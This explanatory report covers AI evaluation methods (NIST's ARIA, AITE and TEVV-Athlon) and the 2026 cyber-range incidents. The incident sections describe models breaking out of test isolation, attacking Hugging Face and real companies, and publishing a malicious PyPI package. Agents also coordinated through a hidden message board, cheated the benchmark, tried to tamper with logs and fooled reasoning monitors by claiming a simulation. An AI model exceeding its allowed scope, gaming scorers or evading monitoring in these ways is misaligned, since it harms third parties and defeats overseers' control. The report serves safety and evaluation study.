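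The NSF has funded testbeds in agriculture, transportation, disaster response and other fields, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Its audit of the AI Action Plan's 103 recommendations found that, by late August 2026, the administration had completed a public administrative step for seven and partly implemented 54. The status of another 33 could not be verified from public records.

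## ARIA and AITE, two NIST programmes that involve several parties

NIST runs two programmes in which several parties share the work of a test. A utility that tests its own model on Mjölnir can decide alone which results matter, but these parties may want different things from the test. In ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), developers submit chatbots, people try them out, and annotators judge the conversations. In AITE (AI Technology Evaluation), some participants supply secret test data and others supply models. NIST does the scoring in both programmes but leaves others to decide what score is good enough.

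### The ARIA pilot

Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025). Each application handled one or more of three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, a chatbot discusses a series without giving away parts of the plot. In Meal Planner, it suggests food that fits the user's diet, and in Pathfinder it helps plan a trip.

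Every scenario has a guardrail that specifies what the chatbot must withhold and what it may share. NIST counts both revealing prohibited information and withholding permitted information as violations. Developers therefore can't get a good score by making a chatbot refuse every request. For example, a chatbot that refuses to discuss television at all fails the TV test.

The testing had three levels:

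- Model testing uses a fixed script. The meal planner got eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including requests for a vegetarian version, a version for under $50 and one for a coeliac patient.
- In red teaming, people try to break the guardrail, for instance by getting the meal planner to include an allergen or the travel planner to invent a landmark.
- In field testing, people use the chatbot for a purpose of their own, such as planning a meal they might cook, and stop when they have what they need.

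Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues. They made 1,582 annotations, of which 964 dealt with risks and only 62 with the dynamics of the conversation. The testers also filled in questionnaires, in which red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, and field testers rated qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy from 1 to 7.

### How the index combines the answers

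NIST's Contextual Robustness Index turns all these answers into a score from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain the calculation and publish three examples based on 196 sessions, 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. They call the structure a measurement tree, because each score summarises the scores on the branches below it:

1. Combine the answers to each question into an item score.
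2. Average the item scores separately for annotators and testers. For field testers, take the median instead.
3. Average the annotators' score and the testers' score to get a score for that level of testing. The fixed script has only annotators' scores.
4. Take the highest of the three levels as the overall score.

In red teaming, for example, the annotators' eight item scores for the meal planner average 3.74, and the red teamers' two item scores average 3.05. The mean of these two averages is 3.39.

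| | Travel | TV | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each one covers a different application and task. The scores also have no margins of error.

Taking the highest score is a cautious rule, since good results in two kinds of test can't offset a risky result in the third. It also means that only one of the three levels determines the overall score. The meal planner would still have scored 6.30 if the red teamers and field testers had found nothing wrong with it. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that its high scores on the script come from small samples.

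The use of the median determined the TV application's overall score. The field testers' five item scores were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0.00, which have a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. With the mean, the field-testing score would drop from 4.29 to 3.46. Red teaming would then be the worst level, and the overall score would be 3.55.

NIST chose which questions would count towards the index only after testing ended. Choosing afterwards makes it easier for designers to influence the result, even unintentionally. NIST says this step can move to the design phase in future and plans to explore weighting the questions.

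### Why the meal planner did badly on the script

The meal planner scored more than twice as high on the fixed prompts as in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three reasons: users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, the model may perform poorly on single automated prompts, or the script may not resemble how people plan meals.

The published item scores make it unlikely that inattentive users explain much of the gap. Annotators judged the dialogues from both levels, with five questions in common. On those five, the meal planner averaged 6.30 for the script and 2.84 for the field tests, and neither figure includes the users' opinions.

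The wording of the script is a more likely cause. Several of its prompts make sense only as replies. One starts with "Actually, this is what I meant", and another asks why the ingredients don't include cheese. If the engineer sent each prompt in a new conversation, the chatbot couldn't have known what the user was referring to. But the scripts for TV and travel also contain follow-up questions, and those two applications performed much better, so the meal planner may have had a weakness of its own. Running the same eight prompts once as a single conversation and once separately would show how much the missing context mattered.

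### When the judges disagree

Annotators saw more risk than testers did in five of the six possible comparisons. The exception was the field test of the TV application, which the users rated at 5.00 and the annotators at 3.58. Most of the questions were different for the two groups, however, so these totals don't show whether they disagreed about the same thing. Two pairs of questions come close to matching:

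| Field testing | Annotators | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| TV: user dissatisfied | 3.06 | 5.00 |
| TV: guardrail violated | 3.26 | 0.00 |
| Meals: user dissatisfied | 1.79 | 1.67 |
| Meals: guardrail violated | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| Travel: user dissatisfied | 1.14 | 1.67 |
| Travel: guardrail violated | 3.42 | 3.33 |

Testers and annotators largely agree about meals and travel but not about TV. Testers are better judges of satisfaction, because an annotator can only guess from the transcript how the user felt. Annotators are probably better judges of spoilers, because they can look up how a series ends, while a tester who hasn't seen it may not realise that the chatbot has given away the ending. The index averages the two groups on every question, which makes sense only if they are equally good at judging everything. It would be better to decide for each question whose answer counts, and to report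 large disagreements separately.

Averaging the groups also gives some questions far more weight than others. In red teaming, the testers answered two of the index's questions and the annotators answered eight, so each of the testers' questions makes up 25% of the red-teaming score and each of the annotators' questions about 6%.

Some of the scores mean less than they seem to. For the guardrail question, testers rated their agreement that the chatbot had, for example, given them information that conflicted with their diet. If NIST spaced the four answers evenly from 0 to 10, as the scores suggest, "strongly disagree" counts as 0 and "disagree" as 3.33. The meal planner's 3.33 would then be the score of a typical user who said no violation had happened. Similarly, 5.00 on a seven-point scale is the middle option.

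The three chatbots scored almost the same on the annotators' "low-value information" item, with 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing and 4.69 each in red teaming. Three products doing different jobs are unlikely to be equally long-winded, so the scores probably reflect how the annotators used the scale or how NIST processed their labels. Only two annotators worked on this category, and they made 65 annotations in all. Even so, it had the highest of the annotators' field-testing scores for each application.

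Annotators can also disagree with one another or fail to reach a verdict. In the pilot's non-calibrated labels, annotators found a guardrail violation 185 times, found none 445 times, and gave no verdict 334 times. NIST also reports a calibrated set with 49 violations and 218 non-violations. (Calibration usually means that annotators discuss examples until they apply a question in the same way.) Violations made up 29% of the verdicts without calibration and 18% with it, although a different mix of dialogues could also have produced that difference.

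When violations are rare, annotators can agree often without being reliable. Suppose two annotators each say "violation" in 18% of cases, completely at random. They will agree in 0.18² + 0.82², or about 70%, of cases. Kappa, the measure that Paul and Nandy used for their incident reports, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the annotators actually agree in 80% of cases, kappa is only (0.80 − 0.70) ÷ 0.30, or 0.33.

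### Spoilers as a stand-in for secrets

NIST uses the three scenarios as proxies for broader risks. According to its instructions for red teamers, TV spoilers stand in for private, proprietary or dangerous information, unsuitable meals for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias, and false travel tips for confident falsehoods in general. This lets anyone take part, because testers can try to extract the ending of a sitcom without exposing anybody's medical records or learning how to make a poison.

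A stand-in task works better when it can go wrong for the same reasons as the real one. Travel is probably the best of the three, because a chatbot that confidently describes a nonexistent ferry is making the kind of error that NIST wants to study. The TV task requires the chatbot to separate what it may tell a user from what it may not, but developers train models specifically to refuse dangerous requests, and few are likely to put the same effort into preventing spoilers. A model could therefore leak spoilers and still withhold other restricted information. An attacker who wants trade secrets also has more reason to persist than a red teamer who wants spoilers.

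The meal planner is the weakest stand-in because forgetting a nut allergy that the user has mentioned is a failure to follow an explicit instruction, whereas harmful bias often involves characteristics that the user never mentioned or didn't want the system to use. It is still a serious test of meal planning, since the wrong recipe could kill someone.

NIST could check these stand-ins by running a few dozen chatbots on both the spoiler task and a task with realistic confidential records, then seeing whether the ones that leak more spoilers also leak more records, after allowing for differences in general ability. Until someone does this, the pilot's results are evidence only about the television, food and travel scenarios it tested. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations, so other organisations can now design scenarios closer to the risks they face.

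### How AITE hides its test data

The scripts in the ARIA report are now public, which makes them less useful as a test because future models may be trained on them. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes data contamination, in which a model has already been exposed to the test data, from task contamination, in which it has been exposed to examples similar to the test.

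Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions of the kind in a public benchmark, but 30 of the benchmark's 100 questions were in its training data. If it has memorised those 30 answers, it will get them all right, along with about 42 of the other 70, and score about 72% instead of 60%.

AITE, which NIST announced in July 2026, guards against this by keeping the data secret. Data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests on the hidden data in a closed environment. Data providers learn how well leading models do on their problem, and model providers learn how their models compare with others. NIST treats the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, the US government's category for material that is sensitive but not classified.

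According to the road map by NIST (2026), the public will see each model's name, task, metric, score and margin of uncertainty. AITE started with three tests, which NIST's *AITE Overview* describes:

| Task | Number of trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tell from a measurement how many quantum dots a device has formed | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Curate variants in images of the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
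| Decide whether video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Weighted cost of errors |

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. For each image, the model gives the probabilities that the image shows two dots, one dot or none, and NIST compares these with an expert's label. If the label is two dots and the model gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the squared errors are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, with a mean of about 0.05. Giving every option one-third scores 0.22, and giving a wrong option a probability of 1 scores 0.67. Lower scores are better, so the metric penalises a confident wrong answer more than an uncertain answer.

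For the genome and video tasks, NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives results only for "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025. Its average error rate on the genome task was 0.561, with a 95% interval from 0.549 to 0.572. This metric weights false alarms and misses equally, so a model that guessed at random or always answered yes would score about 0.5. The example model did significantly worse, and reversing its answers would have lowered its error rate to 0.439.

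Its score of 0.069 on the video task can't be interpreted without the weights, even though it looks excellent. If a miss had a weight of 0.05 and a false alarm a weight of 0.95, a model that never reported an emergency would get a better score of 0.05.

The weights can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A misses 10% of emergencies and raises a false alarm in 2% of quiet scenes, while model B misses 2% and raises a false alarm in 10%. With a weight of 0.9 on misses and 0.1 on false alarms, A scores 0.092 and B scores 0.028, where lower is better. If the weights are reversed, the scores swap. A fire service worried about missing a fire and a control room that already gets too many alerts could reasonably disagree about which model is better.

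Hidden data protects against data contamination much better than against task contamination. Developers know what the genome task is, so they can collect similar images and train on them. The resulting model would suit a laboratory that wants to curate genome variants, but its score would be poor evidence of its ability to read scientific images in general. NIST tells readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, though it hopes that some generalisation will become possible once AITE has many more datasets and tasks.

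Secrecy also doesn't protect a test from the party that supplied the data. A company that provides medical images and also sells a model for reading them has already seen the test data. In that case, NIST has to rely on rules and the company's honesty, or ask for data from a party that isn't competing.

### What outsiders can't check

Keeping test data secret makes results harder to interpret, as with the example model's genome score. A result worse than guessing could mean that the model systematically misreads the images, that it misunderstood the question, or that somebody swapped the labels for "yes" and "no". Any reader could check this on a public test by looking at a few dozen images, but only people with access to AITE's data can do so there.

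Mistakes in a hidden answer key may go uncorrected for years. Cuadron and colleagues could find the errors in τ-bench's airline tasks because those tasks were public. If 2% of the labels in a hidden test are wrong, a perfect model will appear to be wrong 2% of the time, and once the leading models approach that error rate, their ranking will depend partly on which ones happen to share the labellers' errors. Outsiders also can't tell whether the items cover the difficult cases; a set of video frames, for example, might contain many burning buildings and no floods.

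Testers can help readers judge a test's quality without publishing all of it. They could release a random sample of items and replace them with new ones, let outside experts inspect unpublished items under a confidentiality agreement, or publish old items when they retire them. Each option gives up a little secrecy, but a random sample of 200 from the 10,000 genome trials would expose only 2% of the test. If 10% of the labels were wrong, the sample would probably contain about 20 mistakes, more than enough to reveal the problem.

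### Deriving tests from an organisation's own goals

NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation) is a method organisations can use to design their own tests. A hospital that wants a meal planner, for example, can learn only a limited amount from ARIA's questions about hot dogs, and nothing about menus from AITE's quantum dots. The draft calls the activities in which people test the system "Events". Together with "Tools", these produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

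Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the draft's four stages. Here is how the imaginary hospital might go through them:

1. **Articulate and organise.** The hospital states its goals. No patient should get a dish that contains an allergen on their record, and dietitians should spend less time on menus.
2. **Define and construct.** It turns the goals into things it can measure, such as allergen errors per 10,000 dishes and minutes of work per menu. It then plans two Events, a simulation with past patient records and a trial in which dietitians check every dish before it leaves the kitchen.
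3. **Apply and measure.** The planner suggests 30,000 dishes in the simulation and 2,000 in the trial, without an allergen error in either. Dietitians take nine minutes per menu instead of fifteen.
4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** The hospital works out what the results do and don't support.

The formula that gives the mileage for a self-driving car also puts the error rate here below about 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence if the simulation is counted, but only below about 1 in 670 from the trial alone. The stricter limit holds only if the simulated records resemble real ones. If the simulation used typed records but some wards still write allergies by hand, the hospital has no evidence about the patients on those wards. It should either test those wards or keep a dietitian's check there.

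Marks, an adviser on risk and compliance, would ask what the hospital was trying to learn, why it chose these measurements, what assumptions affected the results, and what it didn't test. He worries that companies will turn the framework into another checklist. He says the draft itself warns of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. If the hospital promised its managers nine minutes per menu, for example, dietitians might start checking less carefully.

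### Who sets the criteria

TEVV-Athlon lets the organisation that uses a system choose the tests, the weights and the pass mark. That organisation knows its own work best, and Marks considers this flexibility part of the framework's value. But the hospital's managers may want to save money, and the patients who would suffer from a mistake have no say unless the managers invite them. The four stages also allow an organisation that has already bought a system to design a test it will pass. Two hospitals' results may also be impossible to compare, which makes it hard for a third to learn from them.

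When a neutral body chooses the tests, as NIST did for ARIA, every supplier takes the same ones and none can tailor them to its own product. The neutral body still makes choices that affect the results, such as using the median, which raised the TV application's score. Schwartz and colleagues explain that NIST doesn't define thresholds or recommend metrics to other evaluators. NIST official Mark Przybocki told GovCIO Media & Research, in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, that a single number often isn't enough to describe an AI system. ARIA doesn't certify products, so somebody else has to decide whether a score of 2.88 is safe enough.

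AITE leaves much of the choice of tasks to data providers. This should make the tasks more realistic, because data providers have real problems to solve, but it could leave out people whose problems nobody has collected data on. In the early phases, NIST will choose among data providers partly by how easy their tests are to add, which may favour tidy datasets with clear answers.

Lawmakers have so far mostly avoided setting detailed criteria themselves. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act imposes general obligations on AI systems and leaves the technical guidance to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies draw up. It argues that a standard for robustness has to state which aspect of performance should stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand, and that both depend on the use. A single pass mark would therefore not suit all AI systems,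 since a hospital needs a stricter one than a TV guide does.

NIST is writing a "zero draft" on AI testing, an early text that standards bodies can take up and change. These bodies bring together people with different interests and seek consensus, which gives the result more legitimacy than one agency's opinion. They are also slow, and a patients' group is less likely than a large company to have time to take part. The planned draft relies on "organization-defined requirements", so the organisations that run the tests would still have to make many of the hard choices.

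Developers have also agreed to choose evaluators for themselves. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Without uniform rules, evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess and face possible conflicts of interest. An evaluator that depends on a company for access, and perhaps for its next contract, can't easily insist on a test the company doesn't want.

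The choices should be divided among these parties. People who know the work and people who could be harmed are best placed to name the failures that matter. An independent body is better placed to keep the data and run the tests. Whoever is responsible for the consequences should set the pass mark before seeing the results.

The parties don't always have to agree on weights. Greenberg and colleagues show that measurement trees with the same structure have a partial order, in which one tree ranks below another only if its score is no higher at any point in the tree. Suppose three meal planners take the same tests:

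| | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner X | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.0 | 4 |
| Planner Y | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.0 | 5 |
| Planner Z | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.7 | 5 |

X has less risk than Y at every level, so everyone should prefer X to Y whatever weights they use, assuming the differences are too large to be due to chance. X and Z are harder to compare because Z has the lower mean but X has the lower maximum. A buyer who cares mainly about ordinary use will prefer X, while one who fears attackers will prefer Z.

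For this reason, publishing the separate scores is more useful than arguing over the best formula for combining them. NIST published ARIA's item scores, so anyone can recalculate the TV application's result with a mean instead of a median. Przybocki says future versions will let agencies and industries adapt the scores to their own tolerance for risk. Agencies and industries that do this should have to publish their weights too. Otherwise, a supplier could try many combinations and advertise the one that makes its product look safest.

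## Cyber ranges whose isolation failed in 2026

Tests of hacking ability are risky because the tester asks a model to break into computers and has to make sure that all of them belong to the test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed tests in which models had acted against real organisations or people.

### What happens in a cyber range

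A cyber range is a network of machines built for practising or testing attack and defence. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes the institute's ranges as simulated networks that mimic real systems. A common exercise on cyber ranges is capture the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag, from another machine by any method it can find. Success is easy to check because a model that submits the right flag has presumably broken in.

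Companies protect their public models with classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests. Testers turn these off in a cyber range to measure what the model itself can do. With the classifiers on, a low score might only mean that they had worked, and testers would learn little about what an attacker could do after getting past them. Anthropic kept its models' safety training in these tests but removed the classifiers and the usual monitoring, which it says is safe only if the test is properly contained.

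Poor isolation can also make the score misleading. A model with internet access may find the answer online, and the success check then records a break-in that never happened. If models in separate runs can exchange messages, the runs are no longer independent, so 50 successes may reflect one discovery that the other 49 runs copied.

### OpenAI's models broke out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to get a flag. The test machines had no direct internet access and could reach only an internal server that supplied software packages. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for ExploitGym's solutions.

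A fuller account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), traces the incident back to May, when agents in training runs began using the package server as a message board. One OpenAI team noticed some of the messages in late May, along with forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled an outage of the server in early July didn't know about the message board. Their staff rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July agents had a new message board. On 9 July one of them broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and by 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines.

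Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary with the same title as the report that the agents developed a cheat for the whole of ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it and also tried to tamper with logs.

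That effort was unnecessary because OpenAI's internal version of ExploitGym didn't check whether a model had used the intended flaw, although the agents had read online that the benchmark's scorer does. A flag obtained by cheating would have counted as a success. OpenAI could therefore have mistaken skill at finding answers for the ability to exploit software, even if no agent had accessed Hugging Face.

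OpenAI asked for the independent investigation to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the missed warnings in May and the events of 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters, so outsiders depend on OpenAI's account of both.

### Anthropic's models had an open connection

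OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. It began on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in ranges built by a contractor, Irregular, had left the connection open:

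- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company of the same name. It gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but kept going.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public Python Package Index. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems.
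- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction stating that the models did not "escape" their test environment. The distinction affects the repair, because closing a connection that someone left open is much easier than building a range that a skilled attacker can't break.

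In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some runs with internet access that its first search had missed. One of them, from January, was a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried and failed eight times to end the task, and eventually attacked a stranger's machine.

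Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to read. On 9 September, Anthropic reported that the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all four again is some evidence that the search works, although Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

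Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had said they were in a simulation, and Anthropic had largely accepted that as the reason for their behaviour. In September, after experiments that included replaying parts of the incidents, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It now described their behaviour as misaligned because they tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

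The two explanations are compatible, since the open connection let the models reach real companies and their reckless behaviour led them to attack. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. METR has agreed to investigate them, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### AISI allowed internet access

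AISI was comparing two ranges by running seven models on the same challenge, 122 runs in total. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network, and AISI stopped every run within an hour.

AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two occurred in one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found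 and used, so the runs weren't fully independent.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published by AISI in October, reports that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. Models from other companies produced similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The study recommends that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. In a post on the same day, AISI (2026) added that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

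### Isolation that nobody had tested

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open. They could have found it with a simple check before each session, in which a program inside the range tries to load a few public websites and the session starts only if every attempt fails. This check wouldn't have helped OpenAI, whose test machines had no direct connection. Finding an indirect route out requires attacking the range itself.

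In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks its outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape first, without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The only outside connection should be to the model itself. OpenAI is adding layers of network control so that breaking into one service no longer gives a model access to the internet.

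### Scope, names and impossible tasks

None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to attack, and they wrongly stated that it had no internet access. A model told this can conclude that any working connection it finds is part of the simulation. Anthropic therefore recommends the instruction "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the network is misconfigured. AISI also hadn't told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

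The Australian government's November guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. It advises them to limit agents' permissions, use credentials they can quickly revoke, and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

Giving the fictional company the same name as a real one was an avoidable mistake. Internet standards reserve web addresses ending in ".example" or ".test" for uses like this, so no real company can own one. These addresses make a range look slightly less real, so a designer may prefer invented names that look ordinary. Someone then has to check that no real company has registered those names, and repeat the check before later tests.

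Impossible tasks seem to have been a larger problem. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face attack. At AISI, faulty prompts in some runs led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge without going out of scope. AISI notes that the prompts don't fully explain the behavior, because agents also went out of scope in some runs with correct instructions.

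Testers need very hard tasks to find a model's limits, so they can't remove every task that no model has solved. They can instead use only tasks with a known solution, and run that solution in the range before the test to check that it still works. The agent also needs a way to give up that ends the run. Recording "gave up" separately from "failed" would show testers which models stop when they get stuck, which a capture-the-flag score doesn't show.

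### Monitoring during the test

All three organisations noticed late:

| Test | First attack on outsiders | Tester noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI (ExploitGym) | 9 July | 19 July | 10 days |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April onwards | 24 July | Up to 3 months or so |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months |

Hugging Face had detected and disclosed the break-in by 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. Anthropic had been able to reach two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed anything.

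Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after its tests. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a reviewer who read a random tenth of the transcripts would have had a 47% chance of seeing at least one bad run. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. This result is encouraging but provisional, because Anthropic's first search missed an incident.

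Live monitoring can stop an attack before it does damage. OpenAI had programs that monitored models' written reasoning, but hadn't run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring in all tests of its stronger models that use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

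A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that relies on it. When Anthropic ran its new after-the-fact monitors on the incidents, they missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the same behaviour. Network traffic gives testers separate evidence, since a message to a real website leaves the range regardless of what the model has written about it.

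Stopping a run also affects the score. Suppose a monitor stops 8 of 40 runs, and the model captures the flag in 16 of the other 32. Leaving out the stopped runs gives a success rate of 50%, and counting them as failures gives 40%. If the model would have gone on to find a legitimate solution in all eight, the rate would have been 60%. A tester should report the number of stopped runs along with the score, because the score is least reliable for the model that goes out of scope most often.

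### What laboratories and contractors owe each other

Models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached outside organisations during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and that Irregular described the episode as the same issue Anthropic had already disclosed. OpenAI also attributes its case to a misconfigured test environment. When several laboratories use the same outside tester, a single mistake can affect them all.

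Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, the contractor that built the ranges. Irregular could have discovered the problem by testing the network, and Anthropic, which wrote the prompt, could have discovered it by reading the transcripts sooner. Because either could have found it, a general promise to share responsibility wouldn't have been enough. A contract should name who checks the isolation before each session, who watches the runs and can stop them, and who must notify the victims. The laboratory should also ask for the record of the isolation check before it hands over a model without safeguards.

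Large organisations need the same clarity internally. OpenAI's team had seen the message board in May, but the people responding to the July outage did not know about it. OpenAI now promises clearer rules on when to raise concerns, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

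Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its new practices. The practices are sensible, but they give Anthropic some control over how outsiders test its models. For instance, if a tester wants internet access, Anthropic will help decide whether the tester can reliably detect and stop runs that go out of scope. Public guidance like Australia's gives testers a standard that doesn't come from the company whose models they are testing.

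### The case for and against internet access

The main argument for internet access is external validity. Human attackers can read manuals and download tools, so a model tested without internet access may look less dangerous than it is. Its developer might then release it with too few safeguards, which could do more harm than testing it with access would have done.

Although internet access makes a test more realistic, it puts people at risk who never agreed to take part. It may also make the score less trustworthy, because websites change between runs, agents can look up solutions, and anything one agent leaves online may help the next.

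Testers can avoid much of this by copying the tools and manuals into the range beforehand. The copies stay the same in every run, but the agent can't use anything the testers left out. A server that fetches packages on request is more flexible, but the models escaped through the one OpenAI had. Testers therefore have to treat every service a model can reach as part of the range's isolation.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October 2026, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests, and that it could resume most of its evaluations. AISI used to allow internet access as standard in its cyber tests. It now requires a justification each time, and is building controls that let agents reach some services but not others.

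A tester could measure the value of internet access by running the same tasks offline with copied tools and, for a small number of closely watched runs, with a restricted connection. If the success rates were 40% offline and 42% connected, the connection would hardly be worth the risk. If the connected rate were 70%, the offline score would seriously understate what an attacker could do with the model, provided the transcripts showed that the extra successes were real break-ins and not answers found online.

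## Re-creating incidents in simulation when the model may recognise the test

The transcript of a cyber-range incident doesn't show what the model would have done if a warning had appeared or its target had looked different. To find out, Anthropic restarted the recorded runs after editing a piece of evidence, and also built new simulated scenarios and put several models through them. A language model may work out that a simulated scenario is fake and act differently as a result, a problem that driving simulators mostly don't have.

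### Restarting a run after an edit

To restart a run, the researchers cut the transcript at a chosen action, edit something the model has just read, and let the model continue. They generate many continuations with the edit and many without it, and a language model grades whether each one includes the harmful action. When a continuation lasts several turns, another Claude model makes up the tools' replies.

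Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It might have doubted that the company was real or assumed that it had permission. The researchers tested the first explanation by inserting a domain registration record for a business that was years old. They tested the second by adding either a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted or a more forceful note from the operator.

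| Edit | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Registration record | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Notice on the system | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Operator's note | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The original run involved both a real company and a missing permission, so the transcript couldn't show which of them affected the model's behaviour. The restarts test the two factors separately. Every continuation has the same history up to the edit, so any difference in the rates must come from the edit or from chance.

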